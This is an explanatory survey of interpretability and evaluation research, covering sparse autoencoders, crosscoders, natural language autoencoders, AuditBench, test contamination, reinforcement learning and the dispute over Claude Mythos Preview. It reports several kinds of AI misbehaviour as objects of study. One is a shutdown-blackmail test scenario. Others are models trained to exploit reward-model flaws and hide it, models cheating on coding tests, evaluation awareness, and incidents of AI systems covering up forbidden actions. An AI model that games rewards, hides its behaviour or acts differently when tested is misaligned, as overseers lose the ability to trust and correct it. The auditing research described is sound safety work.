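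Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids in the chains that make up proteins. A chain folds into a shape that brings distant parts of it into contact, but the models are not given the shape. In 2020 researchers at Salesforce compared the models' attention with known protein structures and found attention heads that linked amino acids in contact. Another group then trained a simple classifier on attention patterns, using only 20 proteins with known structures, and it predicted contacts better than an established statistical method. Tracking contacts can help a network fill in the gaps more accurately, because when one of two touching amino acids changes during evolution, the other often has to change too.

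These researchers could compare what they saw inside the network with something outside it, such as a drawn outline or a measured structure. Most of what a language model represents has no such reference.

### Sparse autoencoders

Examining neurons one at a time doesn't always work, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated concepts. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept is a direction in the space of activations and involves many neurons at once. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Concepts represented this way hardly interfere with one another if only a few are active at a time.

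A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover these directions. It learns a long list of them, $d_1, d_2, \dots$, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations *h* from a few of them:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the activity of feature *i*, which can't be negative, and *b* is a learned constant. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Some versions drop the activity penalty and instead keep only the most active features.

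This objective does not specify what each feature represents, so researchers read the passages where a feature is most active, or have a language model read them and suggest a label. They can test the label by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations, a method called steering, and seeing how the output changes.

Some researchers now doubt that networks need this treatment. Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an image model used in much of the early research. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in a version with ordinary design improvements, the same size and the same training data.

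Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried using individual neurons of open language models for safety work. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained tools. Comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

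### Comparing two models

A sparse autoencoder can produce more than a hundred thousand features, too many to read through. Researchers can narrow the search by looking only for differences between two models. A crosscoder learns a single set of features for both models, even if their activations have different dimensions. But its training favors features that help reconstruct both models' activations, so it tends to miss features that only one model has.

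Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore set aside some features for each model. If $x^A$ and $x^B$ are the two models' activations on the same text, the main part of the loss is

$$\|x^A-\hat x^A(f_A, f_S)\|^2 + \|x^B-\hat x^B(f_B, f_S)\|^2$$

The shared features $f_S$ help to rebuild both sets of activations, while $f_A$ can help only with model A and $f_B$ only with model B. The researchers trained this version on 100 million matched pairs of activations. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. Here are three of the features they found, and what happened when they made each one stronger or weaker:

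| Feature | Found only in | Stronger | Weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen | Propaganda in reply to a question about Tiananmen Square | A more truthful answer, where the model normally refuses |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | Claims of American superiority | No interpretable effect |
| Refusing copyrighted material | GPT-OSS | Refusal to give a sandwich recipe, for copyright reasons | Attempts at text the model would normally decline to produce |

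Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political features because of earlier research, but they hadn't known about the copyright feature, so it is their best example of a real discovery. It controls whether the model refuses to recite copyrighted text, not whether the model remembers that text. When they weakened the feature, the model mostly made up text instead of reciting the real work.

To check that a feature belonged to only one model, the researchers used a separately trained linear map to translate it into the other model's activations, then steered both models. All the features in the table got the highest possible score for producing different behaviour in the two models. This means that Llama has no matching direction with the same effect, though it may still have a concept of Chinese propaganda.

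Most of the features set aside for one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers first selected features whose automatic labels sounded concerning, so they could have missed important ones with harmless-sounding labels. The results also varied with the random seed. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs with the same settings, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. The researchers recommend the method for initial screening, followed by other tests.

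### Turning activations into text

Features still need labels, and a sparse autoencoder can miss concepts that are rare in its training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did without a list of features and trained a language model to describe activations in words. Their method uses two modified copies of the model under study. A "verbalizer" receives an activation *h* in place of a word and writes a description *z*. A "reconstructor" sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error:

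$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor (AR) learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, earning a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the original text and guessed what a model would need to consider to continue it. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised that to 60 to 80%.

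The descriptions helped Anthropic explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, Russian appeared in the descriptions long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't change the language of the reply. The model seemed to have inferred that the user's first language was Russian, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They searched the training data and found such examples.

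The researchers also tested whether changing a description would change the model's behaviour. They had Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They edited it to mention a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When they added a large enough multiple of this difference, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

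### Signs that a model recognises a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model can tell it is being tested, because it may behave differently in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and models sometimes mention it in their written reasoning. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and it has the chance to blackmail the engineer. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about being tested, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

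To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had another model read the descriptions. If even one description referred to an evaluation, they counted the response as aware. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems, and less than 1% on real conversations from users who had allowed training on their data. On a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the rate was 16%, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

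The 26% figure depends heavily on the method. If descriptions were independent and each had only a 0.6% chance of mentioning an evaluation, 50 descriptions per response would flag 26% of responses. But the same method gave a far lower rate on real conversations, so random errors can't easily explain the difference. A description also counted if it named a benchmark's format, as in "Consistent with swebench task format". Recognising a well-known benchmark is a weaker form of awareness than suspecting a safety test.

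Nobody can directly observe whether a model represents its situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the rate on all six tests they tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to look like ordinary requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven tests, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, probably because the 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the rates are useful for comparing tests but don't show how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

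### The auditing game

They also gave the tool to an AI agent that had to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The model's makers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed flaws in the reward models that grade AI systems' answers during training. They then trained it to exploit most of those flaws and to hide that it was doing so. To succeed, the agent had to find this common cause of the habits.

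Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder wasn't trained on the invented study, but it began as a copy of the altered model, whose weights already contained that information.

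Agents with the tool still failed at least 85% of the time. The tool helped them connect the habits to a cause but didn't help them find significantly more habits. When the researchers applied the tool just before the network's midpoint, its descriptions mentioned reward models, but when they applied it two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned only particular biases.

### Invented details

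The descriptions often contain false statements. In the rabbit example, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which didn't appear in the prompt. Readers can catch that kind of error by checking the prompt, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the Opus 4.6 version's statements were plausible 64% of the time when they concerned the theme of a text, 28% when they named a person or thing, and 24% when they gave a detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes. They also put more trust in claims that recur at several nearby tokens, because they found that these were more often true.

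The same critique tests whether accurate reconstruction requires true descriptions. Its experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the initial training. After reinforcement learning, 99.3% of the statements were implausible, yet the reconstructions explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% after normal initial training. Even with normal initial training, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

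This may be partly because the false summaries still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly. Training on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that word, was enough to explain 67% of the variance. The false statements may also have followed a pattern that the reconstructor could decode. Either way, a good reconstruction score doesn't show that a description is true. These results come from one small model, so they don't establish how often the larger ones mislead. But they are a strong reason to confirm each finding by other means, as Anthropic did when it searched the training data for mismatched languages.

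The verbalizer is also limited by how much computation it needs. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so researchers can't practically apply it to every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Comparing tools on planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of auditing tools on 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

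| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many generated texts for the model to continue, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Conversations from Petri, Anthropic's tool for acting out invented scenarios | 30.9% |
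| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most effective tools worked without examining the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders, which do examine them, gave little benefit on average but helped in some cases. For one type of model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's successes from 1 of 16 to 8 of 16, while generated prompts raised them to 15 of 16.

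An agent can also fail to use the right evidence when a tool produces it. Some models had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders, so the benchmark can't show how those compare with generated prompts.

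Planted behaviours are convenient because researchers know what there is to find, but they may not resemble natural ones. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than tendencies that develop gradually over long training. However, natural tendencies can also be easy to find. Nobody trained OpenAI's models to hide their habit of mentioning goblins, for example, and users noticed it without special tools.

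The way researchers plant a behaviour also strongly affects how often the agent finds it. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% with the hardest. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Behaviours planted with documents were easier to find, and the model in the auditing game had also learned from documents, so the 12 to 15% success rate may be too high an estimate for other kinds of hidden behaviour.

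The copyright feature and the unexpected Russian replies are better evidence about natural properties because nobody planted them for a test. But they are individual successes, and no one knows how many natural properties the same tools missed.

### From full explanations to practical tools

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on the long-term goal of fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) described a substantial shift over the previous year towards work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

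One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its written reasoning may reveal less about what it is doing. Another reason is a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know why a model acted as it did, and its outputs alone may not show that.

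The team now works on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words, and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

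## How can one tell that an ability is real and was not trained for?

There are two reasons to doubt a model's surprising ability. The ability may be an artefact, for example of an all-or-nothing score or of a probe that learned the task itself. Or it may be real, but the training data may have contained so many examples of the task that it should have been expected. Each doubt requires different evidence. New test sentences can show that a model can translate, but not how much it learned from translations in its training data.

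### Where translation came from

Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2's French by giving it a few English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, and then a new sentence to complete in the same way. They scored the results with BLEU, which compares an output with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, because it was much better at writing English. The best system that, like GPT-2, had learned without a supply of translated sentences scored 33.5.

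Radford and colleagues had removed non-English pages, so they checked how much French was left. A language detector found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text, roughly one five-hundredth of the amount typically used in earlier research on this kind of translation. But some English pages contained French phrases with their translations. On one page, a speaker complained about the word "perfume" and preferred the French "parfum". The researchers published several such examples but didn't count how many were in the text.

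Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, counted the translations in PaLM's training data. They used software to find passages that mixed English with any of 44 other languages. A second program turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and paired sentences whose numbers were close. About 1.4% of the passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. They found more than 30 million translation pairs, and the true number must be higher, because the search covered only whole sentences and pairs that included English.

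The pairs were also good enough to train a translation system. The researchers trained an ordinary one from scratch on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs, and it scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset.

To find out how much PaLM's ability depended on this material, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions with some of it removed. They replaced what they took out, so every version saw the same amount of text. These are the BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt:

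| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The smaller model lost more than half its score without the translations, although they had made up only 0.5% of its training data. The larger model lost 1.8 points, or 3.0 when the prompt contained five examples. It could translate to some extent even after training on text filtered to keep only English, though only from languages that use the Latin alphabet. The filters let some foreign text through. Nobody repeated the experiment at PaLM's full size of 540 billion parameters, where the translations may have mattered even less.

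Translation still counts as unspecified, because nobody chose to include translations in the training data or set translation as a goal. It doesn't meet the stricter standard that Rogers and Luccioni considered, which requires the data to contain no examples of the task. The larger model's results suggest that such examples explain only part of the ability, but the results can't show that the ability would appear without them.

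Searching the training data also improved the tests. Researchers usually ask for a French translation with the label "French:", but many of the translations in PaLM's data used "Français:" instead. When Briakou and colleagues labelled each language with its native name, the share of PaLM's outputs in the correct language rose from 69% to 97% for translation out of English. Earlier tests had therefore underestimated PaLM's ability to translate, which its training data partly explained.

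### Searching for the test questions

The translation pairs in PaLM's training data were examples of the task rather than answers to a particular test. Contamination, where the training data includes the test questions, is a more direct problem because the model may have memorized the answers.

Radford and colleagues checked whether GPT-2 had seen test material during training by looking for runs of eight words that appeared in both its training data and a test. In a group of standard language-modelling tests, an average of 3.2% of the runs also appeared in GPT-2's training data, compared with 5.9% in the tests' own official training sets. On LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, leaving out every overlapping example lowered GPT-2's accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

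The check also found that about 15% of the news articles in CoQA, the question-answering test, were in the training data, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on these. The questions couldn't have been in the data, because CoQA's creators published them after OpenAI had finished collecting links. New questions therefore guard well against memorised answers, even when the model was trained on the passages.

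Exact word matching misses test questions that have been paraphrased or translated. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) therefore combines it with a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. It compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, or about 5 million possible pairs. This is practical for a small set of training tasks, but comparing trillions of tokens of pretraining text as carefully would take far more computation. For most leading models, outsiders can't search the training data.

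### Giving every model the same practice

Even if no test question has leaked, some models will have had more practice than others at the kind of task in the test. Developers may add practice questions to pretraining, or choose the data mixture that gives better test scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, don't regard this as cheating, but it makes comparisons between models misleading.

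The researchers compared 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and split them into those from before and after November 2023. They fitted this formula to the scores:

$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

*A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used in pretraining, and *r* is the score from guessing. Accuracy starts to rise when $\log C$ passes the threshold $c_e$. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at the same amount of computation. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

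They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from chance. The older models gained much more from this training, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

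Memorised test answers probably don't explain the original gap. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, newer models had no clear advantage when researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to each possible answer. When the researchers rewrote the same questions to list the options and ask for one of them, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. This means the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily know more.

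Practice also made these abilities appear in smaller models. Among the older models, MMLU scores first rose above chance at about 10²² training operations, roughly the amount used for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After 64,000 practice examples, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the amount used for the 410-million-parameter Pythia. A straight line relating scores to the logarithm of computation then explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%. Switching to the Brier score without practice had not removed the jump.

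Much of the apparent knowledge threshold on MMLU was therefore probably a threshold for handling the format. The case is weaker for GSM8K, because practising on hundreds of thousands of maths problems can teach a good deal of maths and may have created some of the ability it was meant to reveal. Giving models equal practice makes comparisons between them fairer, but it doesn't show what each model could do beforehand.

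### Examples in the prompt

Worked examples in a prompt raise a similar doubt, because the model may have learned the task from them. In 2023, Sheng Lu and colleagues argued that many supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning combined with memory. On this view, there are fewer separate abilities to explain than the long lists of tasks suggest.

Removing the examples from a model's prompt can indicate whether an ability comes from in-context learning. GPT-3 could usually add two-digit numbers without any examples, so in-context learning can't explain all of that ability.

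Havlík thinks that debates about in-context learning miss what is emergent about these systems, which is how a network's abilities arise from the interaction of its parts. Tracing other abilities back to in-context learning would also leave the most important surprise in place, even if it reduced the number of surprises, because nobody specified in-context learning in GPT-3's training either.

### Controls for probes

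When researchers use a probe to look for information in a model's activations, they have to make sure that the probe isn't producing the result itself. One check is to try the same probe on an untrained network, as Li and colleagues did for OthelloGPT. This comparison is useful because random weights still pass on a lot of information about the input, which a powerful probe may be able to use.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check, called a control task. Suppose a probe is meant to tell nouns from verbs. For the control task, researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. The measure of interest is the difference between the two accuracies:

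$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If a probe is right 97% of the time about grammar and 92% of the time about random labels, its high score on grammar is weak evidence about the model. A simpler probe scoring 97% and 70% would be better evidence that grammar is easy to read from the model's activations. Neither result can show that the model uses the information, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations.

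### From a test score to an ability

A test can be free of contamination and still not measure what its name suggests. Psychologists have long had this problem with traits such as extraversion, which they can't observe directly. They call a measurement construct valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure. A model may pass a maths test without having a general ability to do maths, much as the newer models' lead on MMLU reflected skill with the test's format.

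Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to infer abilities from many tests at once. If several imperfect tests all depend on mathematical reasoning, what their results have in common should be more informative than any single result. But larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a standard analysis from psychology may find a single general ability that mostly reflects model size.

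Kearns makes the same criticism of the combined scores that Ruan and colleagues used in their observational scaling laws. Their method also does not model measurement error separately, so what looks like an ability in its results can be a quirk of particular tests.

In Kearns's statistical model, an AI model's size influences a set of abilities, which determine its test scores, with some error. The statistical model fitted results from a public leaderboard better than the psychological approach did, and it predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach did. This is reasonable evidence that its estimates of the abilities reflect something beyond the individual tests. The statistical model can't show where the abilities came from, because it uses only scores and model sizes.

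### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, but it isn't obvious whether this gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

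The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The same pattern held for programming and for maths problems with pictures.

Suppose, for example, that a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 2% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would have a more than 99% chance of solving each one, while the trained model would solve only the first.

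Yue and colleagues saw signs of this trade-off during training. In one experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

A model given many attempts at a problem may also guess the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the original model solved 25 problems that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one solution used valid reasoning. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests.

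They also measured how likely the original model was to write the trained model's solutions. On the only two competition problems they checked, these were among the kinds of solution it was most likely to write, which suggests that training had selected from existing approaches. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its original at every number of attempts. Comparing models across different numbers of attempts can therefore detect an expansion of ability.

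The result is convincing for the models Yue and colleagues tested, but those had at most 32 billion parameters. They limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond its original abilities. They also suggested that models might learn more from tasks with many steps, where they can act and see the results. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can extend reasoning beyond the original model's.

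How many attempts are realistic also matters. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, calling this an existing ability has little practical meaning, and training that makes it succeed half the time has added something important. Comparing the model before and after training over many attempts can show how likely a solution already was, but people still have to decide how likely it must be to count as an ability.

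### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic said it hadn't explicitly trained the model for these skills, and attributed them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

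Outside evaluations provide good evidence that the ability is real. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level security tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, collected about fifteen security benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in turning a known flaw into a working attack. But these results can't show how the model acquired the skill.

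Some outsiders suspect that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the model directly on security tasks. Such tasks would be easy to set up, because plenty of software is publicly available to attack and a program can check whether an attack worked. They also point out that the model improved more in security than in most other areas, as one would expect if Anthropic had targeted security. But they have no inside information, and uneven results are weak evidence of targeted training. GPT-3, for example, was good at one kind of word puzzle and very bad at another, although nobody had trained it for either.

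The model had also improved in general. Anthropic's system card, the document describing its safety tests, reports large gains over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi notes that the model scored above the previous trend on an index combining many tests, and attributes this partly to the model's size. These gains fit Anthropic's explanation, but general gains and direct training could both have contributed.

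*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all, which is a stronger claim than saying the company didn't explicitly train these skills. Ordinary programming includes fixing bugs, some of which are security flaws, and a model that learns to recognise a flaw in order to repair it has learned part of what an attacker needs. The skill was an unplanned side effect of deliberate training in programming if it came from fixing bugs, but it was a target of training if Anthropic rewarded successful attacks.

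Anthropic's training records could show whether the model's security ability was trained for. The most useful record would be a list of the reinforcement-learning tasks, including any security exercises among the programming tasks. Security scores from checkpoints before and after each stage of training would show when the ability improved. Testing each checkpoint with many attempts per problem would help, because reinforcement learning might only have made an existing skill more reliable.

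The most direct test would be to repeat the training without the security tasks, as Briakou and colleagues did with translations. Researchers could also train an older model on the same security tasks and see how much of the gap closed.

Outsiders can't do any of this. Anthropic gave access to a group of organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available. They can test the model, but they can't inspect its training data, its earlier checkpoints or the tasks that earned rewards. Anthropic has commercial reasons to keep these private, and publishing exercises that teach a model to attack computers would also be dangerous. Independent auditors could examine the records in confidence, but repeating the training would still require Anthropic's data and a lot of computing power.
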